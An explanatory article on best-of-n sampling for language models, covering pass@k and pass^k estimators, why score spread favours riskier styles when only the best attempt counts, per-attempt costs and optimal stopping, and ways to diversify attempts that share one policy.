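# How AI attempts change when only the best of several counts

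## What it means for only the best attempt to count

Best-of-n selection means running an AI model n times on the same task and keeping the highest-scoring result. It works because language models choose their words partly at random, so one run may succeed where another fails. A model that gets one try should use the approach most likely to work, but a model that gets eight may do better if it spends some of them on less likely approaches.

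OpenAI's coding tool Codex is a simple example. Its cloud version takes a written request, such as a bug to fix, and returns a set of changes to the user's code. According to *Codex CLI features*, OpenAI's guide to using the tool from the command line, a user can get up to four solutions to the same request by adding the option `--attempts` with a number from 1 to 4. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists the default as 1. If a programmer asks for four, they can read all four solutions, apply one and discard the rest, so as long as one is right, it hardly matters how bad the others are.

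ChatGPT Codex began offering several code options per task in June 2025 (Gülen, *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, 2025). The code editor Cursor has a similar command, `/best-of-n`, which gives one task to several different models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the code, and another AI agent comments on the results to help the user choose.

Someone or something has to choose the best attempt, and users have found several ways to do this. The customer who wrote *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team* asks Codex for four versions, then pastes them into a separate chat with GPT-5 and asks which best fits the original request. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) includes a script that uses software tests to choose. It commits an attempt that passes and stops with an error if it finds none.

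An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on a task, made without sight of the other runs. The task or question itself is the *prompt*. Whatever judges the attempts is the *verifier*, whether that is a programmer, a second model or a test suite. A model's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it produces its possible outputs for a prompt. Four attempts by one model all come from one policy, so they differ only by chance. Nobody has told the second attempt to try something the first did not. (Cursor's command is a little different, since several models bring several policies.)

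### Measuring success over several attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given prompt is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.2 on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 0.83.

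For a collection of prompts, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the prompts, and pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@k. On a test with two prompts, a model that solves each with probability 0.2 has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@8 of 0.83. A model that solves one prompt with probability 0.4 and never solves the other also has a pass@1 of 0.2, but its pass@8 is only 0.49, because extra attempts don't help on the prompt it never solves.

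Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts per prompt and record whether any worked. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warned that this can give noisy results. Their paper introduced an earlier model also called Codex, and it popularised the estimator that most researchers now use. The evaluator makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

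estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 3 are correct, and the evaluator wants pass@4. There are C(16, 4) = 1,820 possible groups of four attempts. Of these, C(13, 4) = 715 contain only wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 715/1,820, or about 0.61.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give a short proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Every group of four drawn from the sixteen is a fair sample of four attempts, and averaging over all the groups keeps the estimate unbiased while making it less noisy. They also prove that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k, so sixteen attempts cannot give one for pass@32.

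Putting the measured success rate, 3/16, into the first formula gives 0.56 instead of 0.61. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It amounts to drawing four attempts from the sixteen with replacement, so the same failed attempt can count twice, and the answer is too low on average.

Chen and colleagues credit the measure to an earlier paper, *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), in which a system translated pseudocode into working programs by searching through alternative translations until one passed the tests. With a budget of 100 compilations, the system succeeded 44.7% of the time, against 25.6% when it used only its top-ranked translation. The 2021 Codex model showed a larger effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. One problem that Chen and colleagues print had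 a single-attempt success rate of 0.5%, which gives a hundred attempts about a 39% chance of at least one success.

Those gains depend on being able to tell which attempt is right. Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, and in practice the verifier may be much worse. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts and the real tests to choose among them. When the researchers instead picked the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token (a word or part of one), it solved 44.5%, achieving only about a sixth of the gain possible with the real tests.

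*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-n and pass@n separately. Best-of-n draws n attempts and returns the one with the highest verifier score, which may not match the true reward. If the score always matches, best-of-n and pass@n are the same. Before any special training, Google's small Gemma 2B model reached 60.0% on pass@32 but only 26.8% on best-of-32 on a mathematics benchmark. On roughly a third of the problems, the model had found a correct answer but the verifier had chosen a wrong one.

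Many tasks are scored on a scale instead of as pass or fail. For example, a verifier might count how many tests a program passes or measure how fast it runs. For these tasks, the equivalent of pass@k is max@k, the expected highest score among k attempts. The two are the same when the only possible scores are 0 and 1. If a program is run against ten tests, four attempts have a highest score of nine whether all four pass nine tests or one passes nine and the other three pass none.

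### Four ways to combine attempts

Keeping the best is only one way to turn several attempts into a result. Four are common, and they reward different things:

- Keeping the best rewards a correct attempt however rare it is, provided the verifier recognises it.
- Majority voting returns the most common final answer, so it rewards a correct answer only when that answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.
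- Tree search explores several continuations from the same point in an unfinished attempt and drops the weak ones, so it rewards partial work that looks promising before the end.
- Requiring every attempt to succeed rewards consistency, since one failure spoils the set.

The differences are large even for a fixed policy. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability 0.75 and the model makes three. At least one is correct 98% of the time. At least two are correct, which guarantees that the vote goes the right way, 84% of the time. All three are correct 42% of the time, a figure that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses as its own example. For a weaker model with p = 0.2 the three numbers are 49%, 10% and just under 1%. (Tree search has no equally simple formula, because its branches share their beginnings and so are not independent.)

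The measure that requires all k attempts to succeed is called pass^k, and for one prompt it equals p^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer service, where a company cannot serve a customer eight times and keep the best conversation. In the test, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent being tested handles the request. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the one correct state and whether the customer got the necessary information. In the shop setting, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single tries, but it succeeded on all eight tries at a task only about 25% of the time.

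Even 25% is higher than it would be if every task were equally hard, since 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The agent must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. This unevenness also limits how much choosing the best attempt can help. *τ-bench* estimates pass^k with a formula similar to the one for pass@k, C(c, k)/C(n, k). In the example of 16 attempts with 3 correct, pass@4 was 0.61, but the estimate for pass^4 is zero because no group of four attempts can be all correct when only three succeeded.

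*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, reports both how often at least one of three attempts is right and how often all three are. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one attempt right on 54% of the tasks and all three right on 31%. Selecting the best attempt could help only on the other 23%, where some attempts were right and some were wrong. On the rest, the attempts were all right or all wrong, so even a perfect verifier would have done no better than a random pick. On another group of 18 tasks, the model never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had equal scores on the two measures in one part of the benchmark, so its second and third attempts there added nothing to its first.

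The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must behave the same way every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each, and counts an attempt as a success only if it makes exactly the required changes to a database. In a real office, the wrong changes from a failed attempt would stay in the records.

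### What one attempt adds to the others

When only the best attempt counts, a correct attempt helps only if all the others fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, adding a kth attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^(k − 1), which is the chance that the new attempt succeeds and all the earlier ones fail. With p = 0.2, the first attempt adds 0.20 and the eighth adds about 0.04.

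The value of an attempt depends on the other attempts in its set. Suppose a program crashes, there are two plausible causes, and a model always repairs the likelier one. If the other cause is the real one, all four attempts in a set of four will fail. A model that sometimes repairs the less likely cause will do worse with one attempt but may do better with four. The policy that makes the best single attempt can therefore differ from the one that makes the best set, so it matters which one a developer trains.

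Reinforcement learning is a common way to do that training. The model makes attempts, a verifier scores them, and the scores serve as rewards. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its outputs, so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. To choose the adjustment, the program uses the *gradient*, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the chosen objective fastest. The program estimates the gradient from the attempts. It computes the change that would make each attempt more probable, multiplies that change by the attempt's reward, and then adds up the results for all the attempts.

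Changing the objective generally changes the gradient. Walder and Karkhanis point out that training programs often draw several attempts per problem but reward each one separately, which trains for pass@1 even if the finished model will get many tries. Chow and colleagues argue that this mismatch is wasteful. They write that if developers know a model will get several attempts at a mathematics problem, it may be better to train it to explore different strategies than to repeat its best guess.

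The 2021 Codex experiments contained evidence that the two policies differ. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they depart from the most probable next token. Attempts vary more at higher temperatures. Chen and colleagues tested the same 679-million-parameter model at a range of temperatures and found that the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the shift to the greater diversity of the attempts, since pass@k checks only whether at least one program in the set is correct.

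## Why the maximum of several attempts rewards spread

Suppose a model can write a program in either of two styles, and a verifier scores each program on its speed. The safe style uses a standard algorithm, and its scores average 70 with a standard deviation (sd) of 5. The sd measures how far scores typically fall from their average. The risky style uses an unusual algorithm that is sometimes faster, and its scores average 60 with an sd of 15. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

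With one attempt, the safe style is better by 10 points on average. With eight attempts, when the user keeps only the fastest program, the risky style is better by about 4 points. The user throws away the slower programs, so only the risky style's highest score counts.

The calculations below assume that the verifier's scores are accurate and that the attempts are independent. The attempts are not independent if, for example, all eight depend on the same guess about what the user wants.

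### The distribution of the highest score

Let F(x) be the chance that one attempt scores x or less. The highest of n scores is x or less only if every one of them is, so

P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)^n

One safe attempt has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 80, and one risky attempt has a 9.1% chance. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one scores above 80 is 17% if they are all safe and 53% if they are all risky.

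For normal scores, the average of the highest score has a simple form. Each score equals the mean plus the sd times a random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and sd 1. All n attempts share the same mean and sd, so the highest score comes from the highest draw:

expected highest score = mean + sd × e_n

Here e_n is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. Statisticians call ranked draws *order statistics* and have long published tables of their averages. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same expression for language models, as the best average result that any method of choosing among N responses could achieve when rewards are normally distributed.

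| Attempts (n) | e_n | Safe style | Risky style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 78.8 | 86.5 |

The two styles are about level at four attempts, and the risky one pulls further ahead as attempts are added. Each doubling adds a little less than the one before, with e_n rising by 0.39 from four attempts to eight and by 0.34 from eight to sixteen. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the result as a tradeoff between reward and computation, since every extra attempt takes as much computation as the first but adds less.

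Many papers replace e_n with √(2 ln n), which is easy to work with but much too high for small n. It gives 1.18 for two attempts, more than double the true value, and 2.04 instead of 1.42 for eight. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, found that it was still much too high at n = 50, giving 2.80 instead of 2.25. Even for a billion attempts, it gives 6.44 instead of 6.09. They recommend dropping it unless n is "fantastically large". Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a replacement that works from n = 2 upward, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which gives 1.43 for eight attempts.

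### How much average quality to give up

The risky style has the higher expected best score when 60 + 15e_n is greater than 70 + 5e_n. Rearranging the same inequality for any two styles with normal scores gives a break-even rule. The riskier style is better when

(mean given up) / (sd gained) < e_n

In the example, the risky style gives up 10 points of mean and gains 10 points of sd, so the ratio is 1. Since e_n is 0.85 for three attempts and 1.03 for four, the switch comes at four. If the risky style had an sd of only 10, the ratio would be 2 and the switch would not come until 28 attempts. A ratio of 3 would take hundreds, because e_n reaches only 3.04 at n = 500. A user who makes four or eight attempts should therefore accept a lower average only if it buys a good deal of extra spread. (The formula also affects training. If a program rewards a model only for its best score, it can raise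 the reward by widening the spread as well as by raising the mean.)

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) derive a version of this rule for the scores that an imperfect verifier gives to correct and incorrect answers. They find that which group wins depends on the means when n is small and on the variances when n is large, so the group with more spread eventually wins even if its mean is lower. They present their crossover formula, which uses √(2 ln n), as a rough scale. In the safe and risky example, the formula would put the crossover at 1.6 attempts instead of about four, so the table is a better guide for the numbers of attempts people usually make.

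### Only the upper tail counts

The break-even rule uses the standard deviation because a normal distribution is symmetrical, so a larger standard deviation means more very high scores as well as more very low ones. For other distributions, the rule can be badly wrong.

The rule can fail when the extra variance comes only from low scores, which don't raise the maximum. If a bug made one in five of the safe style's programs crash and score 0, the mean would fall to 56 and the sd would rise to about 28. The ratio of mean lost to sd gained would be about 0.6, so the rule would favour the buggy style from three attempts on. But the buggy style's expected best score is never higher, because each attempt is either an ordinary safe attempt or a zero. With eight attempts, its expected best is 76.5, compared with 77.1 for the safe style.

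Two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can still have very different expected best scores. Suppose one style scores 67 nine times out of ten and 97 the tenth time, while another scores 73 nine times out of ten and 43 the tenth. Both have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 9. With eight attempts, the expected best score is 84.1 for the first style and 73.0 for the second.

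A score that beats a share q of all the scores the model could produce is the highest of n with probability q^(n − 1). Its weight in the expected maximum is n × q^(n − 1), compared with 1 in the ordinary average. For eight attempts, the weight is only 0.06 at the median, passes 1 at about the 74th percentile, and reaches 3.8 at the 90th. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses this weight to set how strongly each attempt influences a model in training.

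How fast the expected best rises with more attempts depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. De Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, compare two extreme cases. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who has found one near 1 has little reason to keep looking. If values resemble lottery winnings, the expected best grows almost in proportion to the number of tickets. Normally distributed scores fall in between, because the expected best has no ceiling but each further attempt adds less to it.

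In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Once the number of draws from such a distribution is large, multiplying that number by α multiplies the expected best value by about α^γ, where γ, the tail index, is larger for heavier tails. The mean and variance no longer affect this growth rate.

The paper applies the formula to a venture capital firm that had evaluated about 700 proposals and turned away another 66 promising ones for lack of staff. It estimates γ at about 0.4 from the stock market listings of 2,037 venture-backed companies. At that value, doubling the number of draws raises the expected best by 32%, and evaluating the 66 extra proposals would have raised the value of the firm's investments by almost 4%. For a fund of average size, the estimated gain is about $5 million and the extra staff cost is under $500,000. Listing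 proceeds are only a proxy for the firm's own returns, but the gain would exceed the staff cost even if the estimate were off by a fairly large amount.

A cap on the score can remove the advantage of spread. If the verifier gives no extra credit for scores above 75, perhaps because a program with that score is already fast enough, the safe style does better. Both styles reach 75 in 16% of attempts, but the safe style is more likely to reach any score below that, so its expected best score is higher for any number of attempts. With eight attempts, it is 74.6 for the safe style and 73.8 for the risky one. If the cap is 80 instead, the risky style is ahead at eight attempts, but only by about 0.2 points.

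### Why pass/fail tasks are different

Now suppose the user only cares whether a program reaches a pass mark. If the mark is 80, the risky style passes 9.1% of the time and the safe style 2.3%, so the risky style is better. If the mark is 72, the safe style passes 34% of the time and the risky style 21%, so the safe style is better. Both results hold whether there is one attempt or many.

The same is true of any pass/fail task with a single known prompt. An attempt's success probability p determines its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so nobody can change the spread while holding p fixed. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with p for every k, so taking more risk is not a separate strategy from raising p. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about training. On a single prompt, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the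 same direction and differ only in size.

Yet Chen and colleagues found that their coding model needed a much higher temperature for pass@100 than for pass@1. The difference arises because they averaged over many prompts. On any single prompt, the same temperature is best for every k. For example, a model might solve an easy prompt with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.01 at a low temperature, but with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 at a high temperature. The low temperature then has the better average pass@1 (0.46 against 0.40), but the high temperature has the better average pass@8 (0.78 against 0.54). With eight attempts, the model nearly always solves the easy prompt at either temperature, so the difference in pass@8 comes almost entirely from the hard prompt.

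*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) states this as a general condition. If a higher temperature helps proportionally more on the tasks the model is worse at, more attempts favour a higher temperature.

Experiments with other sources of variety show that variety helps only when it is relevant to the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. With the same prompt every time, pass@100 was 82.1%. Varying the problem-solving instructions raised it to 89.9%, but with grammatical nonsense added to the prompt it was 81.6%. In another test, the researchers added ideas of varying relevance to the prompt. Ideas about the problem itself helped most, while suggestions for baking flavours did not help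 and sometimes did harm.

Their theory explains this with a tradeoff much like the break-even rule. Variety helps more when success rates differ more between instructions, and less when the added instructions make individual attempts worse.

### Ranking candidates by their best of k tries

A user who gives one task to several different models, as Cursor's command allows, has to decide which models to include. Testing every combination would take too long. It would be easier to score each model separately and take the top few, but the average score can be a very poor measure for this purpose.

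Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, studied this problem for teams of people. An organiser picks k candidates, each tries the task independently, and only the best result counts. Suppose k is 10. Some candidates always score 1.01, while others have a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 1,000 and otherwise score nothing, for an average of 1. Ranking by average picks the steady candidates, so the team's best score is 1.01. A team of ten risky candidates has an expected best score of almost 10. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that ranking by average can be up to k times worse than the best choice, but no worse.

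To choose a team of k, they propose ranking candidates by the expected best of k independent tries by each, which they describe as a measure of potential instead of performance. For any k, the team's expected best score is at least a thirtieth of the best possible team's. Ranking candidates by the average of the top 1/k of their scores raises this guarantee to about a sixteenth.

These are worst-case guarantees, but the first measure is exact for repeated attempts by one model, because all the attempts come from the same policy and the expected best of k tries is therefore max@k. In the safe and risky example, ranking by average favours the safe style, while ranking by the best of eight correctly favours the risky one.

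No score given to each candidate separately can be perfect for a mixed team, though, because a candidate's value depends on who else is in it. Kleinberg and Raghu show this with a team of two chosen from three kinds of candidate. The first scores 2 half the time and otherwise 0, the second always scores 1, and the third scores 4/3 half the time and otherwise 0. The second kind is the better partner for the first, with an expected best score of 1.5 against 1.33 for the third. But if one member always scores 1, adding another who does the same leaves the expected best at 1, while adding the third kind raises it to 1.17. Whichever of the second and third kinds a score ranks higher, it will choose the wrong partner in one of these cases. Kleinberg and Raghu use this to prove that no such score can guarantee a result closer to the best than a factor of 9/8.

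Kleinberg and Raghu prove that separate scores fail for some other goals. If a team's value is the number of distinct perspectives its members bring, no test of individuals can guarantee a team whose value is within any fixed factor of the best. Two excellent candidates may have exactly the same ideas, which can't be detected from their separate scores.

*Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler measure that works when the tails are not too heavy. It ranks candidates by the score they exceed with probability 1/√k. For a team of sixteen, that is the score a candidate beats a quarter of the time, which is about 73 for the safe style and 70 for the risky one. The measure therefore favours the safe style, even though the expected best of sixteen attempts is 86.5 for the risky style and 78.8 for the safe one. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only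 that the result will be within a fixed factor of the best, but the measure could easily mislead someone choosing between two similar models.

### When each attempt has a cost

So far we have ignored the resources each attempt uses. Once we count them, an extra attempt is worth making only if the expected improvement in the best score outweighs them. For normal scores, that improvement is sd × (e_(n+1) − e_n), which grows with the spread, so more spread makes more attempts worthwhile.

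Suppose we deduct one point from the best score for each attempt. The safe style then does best with three attempts, for an expected score of 71.2 after deductions, and the risky style does best with eight, for 73.4. If we deduct two points per attempt instead, the safe style does best with two attempts, for 68.8, and the risky style with four or five, for 67.4. A larger deduction favours the safe style because it reduces the number of attempts worth making, and the risky style's wider spread raises the best score less when there are fewer attempts.

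These plans fix the number of attempts in advance, but a user who can look at each result before paying for another can do better. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies an economic model known as Pandora's box, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best one. When all the boxes are alike, the optimal rule is to stop at the first score above a fixed threshold, which is the score at which the expected improvement from one more attempt equals its cost. If there is no limit on the number of attempts, the threshold also equals the expected score after costs.

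With a deduction of one point per attempt, the threshold is 72.5 for the safe style and 76.7 for the risky one. Both are better than the fixed plans, but the risky style gains more because a lucky early score avoids the deductions for all the remaining attempts. With a two-point deduction, the thresholds are 70.0 and 71.1, so the risky style is now ahead, whereas the safe style was ahead under a fixed plan. The safe style leads only when the deduction is more than about 2.5 points per attempt.

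In practice, nobody knows a model's score distribution for a new prompt. Kalayci and colleagues designed a method that estimates the threshold as scores come in, erring on the high side to avoid stopping too soon. On two collections of prompts for chat assistants, it matched the scores of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses. The user may have to wait longer because the attempts run one after another instead of all at once.

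The tail also affects how much to spend in total. De Treville and colleagues report an earlier result about a company that tests product designs, paying for each test and keeping the best design. With a thin upper tail, halving the cost of a test doubles the number of tests the company should run, so total spending stays the same. With a heavy tail, that number more than doubles, so total spending rises.

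## Why identical attempts should not all try the same thing

In the earlier example, a program's crash has two plausible causes, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each cause needs a different repair, and the model can't tell from the error report or the code which one is responsible. A user runs several attempts and keeps any repair that passes the tests.

If every attempt makes repair A, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is 0.6 whether there is one attempt or a hundred.

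Now let each attempt make repair A with probability q and repair B otherwise. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1. Two attempts both fail if the cause is A and both make repair B, or if the cause is B and both make repair A. So

pass@2 = 1 − 0.6(1 − q)^2 − 0.4q^2 = 0.4 + 1.2q − q^2

Pass@2 is highest at q = 0.6, where it reaches 0.76, but the same policy lowers pass@1 from 0.60 to 0.52.

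For k attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6(1 − q)^k − 0.4q^k. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = 1.5^(1/(k − 1))

| Attempts (k) | Best q | pass@k | pass@1 of the same policy | pass@k if every attempt makes repair A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

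If each attempt makes repair B just 10% of the time, pass@1 drops from 0.60 to 0.58, but pass@8 rises from 0.60 to 0.83.

If the report identified the cause, the best policy for any number of attempts would be to always use repair A for cause A and repair B for cause B. The conflict arises because the report is the same in both cases, so the model has to use the same q for both.

### Choosing an attempt as if the others had failed

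Since a pass/fail attempt matters only if all the others fail, it should do whatever would be best if they had all failed. Suppose seven attempts try repair A. If all seven fail, the cause must be B, so the eighth should try repair B, even though A was the more likely cause at the start. Trying repair B adds 0.4 to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, whereas trying repair A an eighth time would add nothing.

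The eighth attempt affects the result only if all the others fail, so a model can choose its approach as if they had, without knowing whether they did. In voting theory's terms, the attempt is pivotal when the others fail. Similarly, one vote decides an election only if the other votes are tied, so a voter who cares only about the result should vote as if there were a tie, taking into account whatever a tie would suggest about the candidates.

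The same rule gives the formula for q. An attempt that makes repair A adds a success if the cause is A and the other k − 1 attempts all make repair B, which has probability 0.6(1 − q)^(k − 1). An attempt that makes repair B adds one with probability 0.4q^(k − 1). If one repair had the higher probability of adding a success, making every attempt slightly more likely to choose it would raise pass@k, so the two probabilities must be equal at the best q.

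The example assumes that the right repair always works. Suppose instead that the right repair is hard to write, so an attempt that chooses it succeeds only 10% of the time. One failure of repair A is then weak evidence against cause A. After three failures, A is still the more likely cause, at 52%, but after four its probability falls just below 50%. A developer planning five attempts should therefore use repair A for the first four and repair B for the fifth.

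Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, reach the same equation from a problem about animals looking for food. Each animal picks a patch without knowing where the others will go, and the group's total counts each visited patch once. They prove that if an animal alone at a patch gets all the food there and animals that meet at a patch get nothing, then animals pursuing their own share spread out in the way that gives the group the highest total possible without coordination. No other rule based only on the number of animals at a patch achieves this for every set of patch values.

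With two attempts at the crash, if every correct repair earns a full reward, repair A is the better choice for both attempts, so pass@2 stays at 0.60. If the attempts split the reward when both are correct, each tries repair A with probability q = 0.8, and pass@2 rises to 0.72. If a correct repair earns a reward only when the other attempt is wrong, q falls to 0.6 and pass@2 reaches its maximum of 0.76.

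Collet and Korman's formula also covers more than two options, and it shows when an unlikely one is worth trying. If three causes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy for two or three attempts is never to try the third repair. With four attempts, the best policy is for each attempt to choose among the three repairs at random, with probabilities of 51%, 38% and 11%.

### One policy for attempts that cannot tell themselves apart

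Two attempts would be certain to fix the crash if one made repair A and the other made repair B. Attempts that share a policy can't reliably split the repairs this way, because they get the same prompt and nothing in it distinguishes the first attempt from the second. The best option is for each to choose a repair at random, which gives a 0.76 probability that at least one fixes the crash, instead of 1.

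Collet and Korman show that the best shared policy always achieves more than 63% of what k coordinated searchers could. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, consider searchers who open boxes one after another, looking for a single prize. When every box is equally likely to hold the prize, searchers who cannot coordinate take about twice as long as those who can.

Game theorists study a closely related problem called *imperfect recall*, in which a decision-maker forgets something they knew earlier. The best-known example is in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember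 whether they have already passed one.

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1, and neither ever gets home. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 at each intersection averages 4/3, because they sometimes pass the first exit and take the second, which leads home. The driver can't tell the two intersections apart, so one policy has to cover both, just as one policy covers all of a model's attempts.

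Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker may face the same choice more than once in a single run of events, without being able to tell the occasions apart. They credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell, who was thinking of an organisation whose many agents follow the same instructions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that if the members of a team can have separate instructions, some fixed plan always does at least as well as randomising. For the crash, that plan is to try one repair of each kind.

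Later work makes the link to copies of an AI system explicit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives as one reason for studying the subject that an agent may run as several copies, none of which knows what another has just learned. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no sharp distinction between a forgetful agent, several copies of one agent, and identical agents that all follow the same strategy.

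Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's situation was paradoxical. Suppose the driver cannot randomise and plans never to exit. On reaching an intersection, they reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting would be worth 2 on average, more than the 1 they expect from the plan. They now want to abandon the plan, although they have learned nothing new. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent.

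Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that in a team with a common goal, nobody can improve on the best shared policy by changing only their own behaviour. At q = 0.6, for example, a second attempt at the crash adds 0.24 whichever repair it makes. To do better, both attempts have to change, one towards A and the other towards B. Emmons and colleagues show that such a joint change nearly always helps when the best shared policy is random. In the games they generated with random payoffs, the best shared policy they found was random 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the size of the game.

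### Random policies from uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning has a case similar to the crash example. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) studies an objective called ReMax, which Koyamada and colleagues first proposed in a 2022 preprint. ReMax scores a policy by the highest reward among M tries, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about each action's value.

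In the paper's first example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the first is the good one with probability 0.75. With one try, the best policy always takes the first action. With two or more, the best policy chooses between the actions at random. For two tries, it takes the first action with probability 0.75 each time, and its average reward is 0.81, compared with 0.75 for always taking the first action.

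A second example shows that the size of the possible reward matters as well as its average. One action always gives a reward of 2. The other gives a large prize with a small probability, for an average reward of 1, and repeating it always gives the same outcome. If the prize is 2 or less, the second action can never beat the first, so the best policy ignores it. If the prize is 10, the best policy for two tries takes the second action about 31% of the time, despite its lower average.

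ReMax also extends the rule about failed attempts to graded scores. Each attempt gets credit only for the amount by which it beats the best of the others, so an attempt that doesn't beat the best of the others gets none.

Nishimori and colleagues used the objective to train agents on simple video games. Researchers usually add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that an agent keeps exploring. On four small games, agents trained with ReMax and no bonus did better than comparable agents trained with the bonus. On the larger game Craftax, both approaches reached 11.9% of the maximum reward. The training method allows a fractional number of tries. A small incentive for variety was enough on the small games, where scores were highest at 1.2 to 1.4 tries and fell at two or three.

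### How often attempts repeat one another

The random differences between a language model's attempts may not affect anything important. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer a question by searching, reading the results and searching again. They ran four attempts per question and found that the first search queries were nearly identical. For one question, the agent had to find the number of the NASA award that had supported a particular researcher's work. In all four attempts, it put every name in the question into the same query, found the same wrong award number in a different paper, and used up its remaining searches without finding the right one.

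A remedy called DivInit changes only the first query of each attempt. The model writes 16 candidate queries at once, a program picks the four with the fewest words in common, and one attempt starts from each. In tests on questions that require combining several documents, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose by five to seven percentage points for four of the five models. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, it rose from 38.6% to 46.0%.

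On one benchmark, choosing the four most different queries from the 16 gave a success rate of 34.0%, compared with 27.2% for four drawn at random. Repeating the selection at later searches brought no further gain. Attempts that began with different documents tended to stay different without further help.

*Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar way to coordinate attempts at mathematics problems. One model writes four short outlines together, each proposing a different approach. A second model then writes a full solution from each outline. To make more attempts, the researchers repeat the process.

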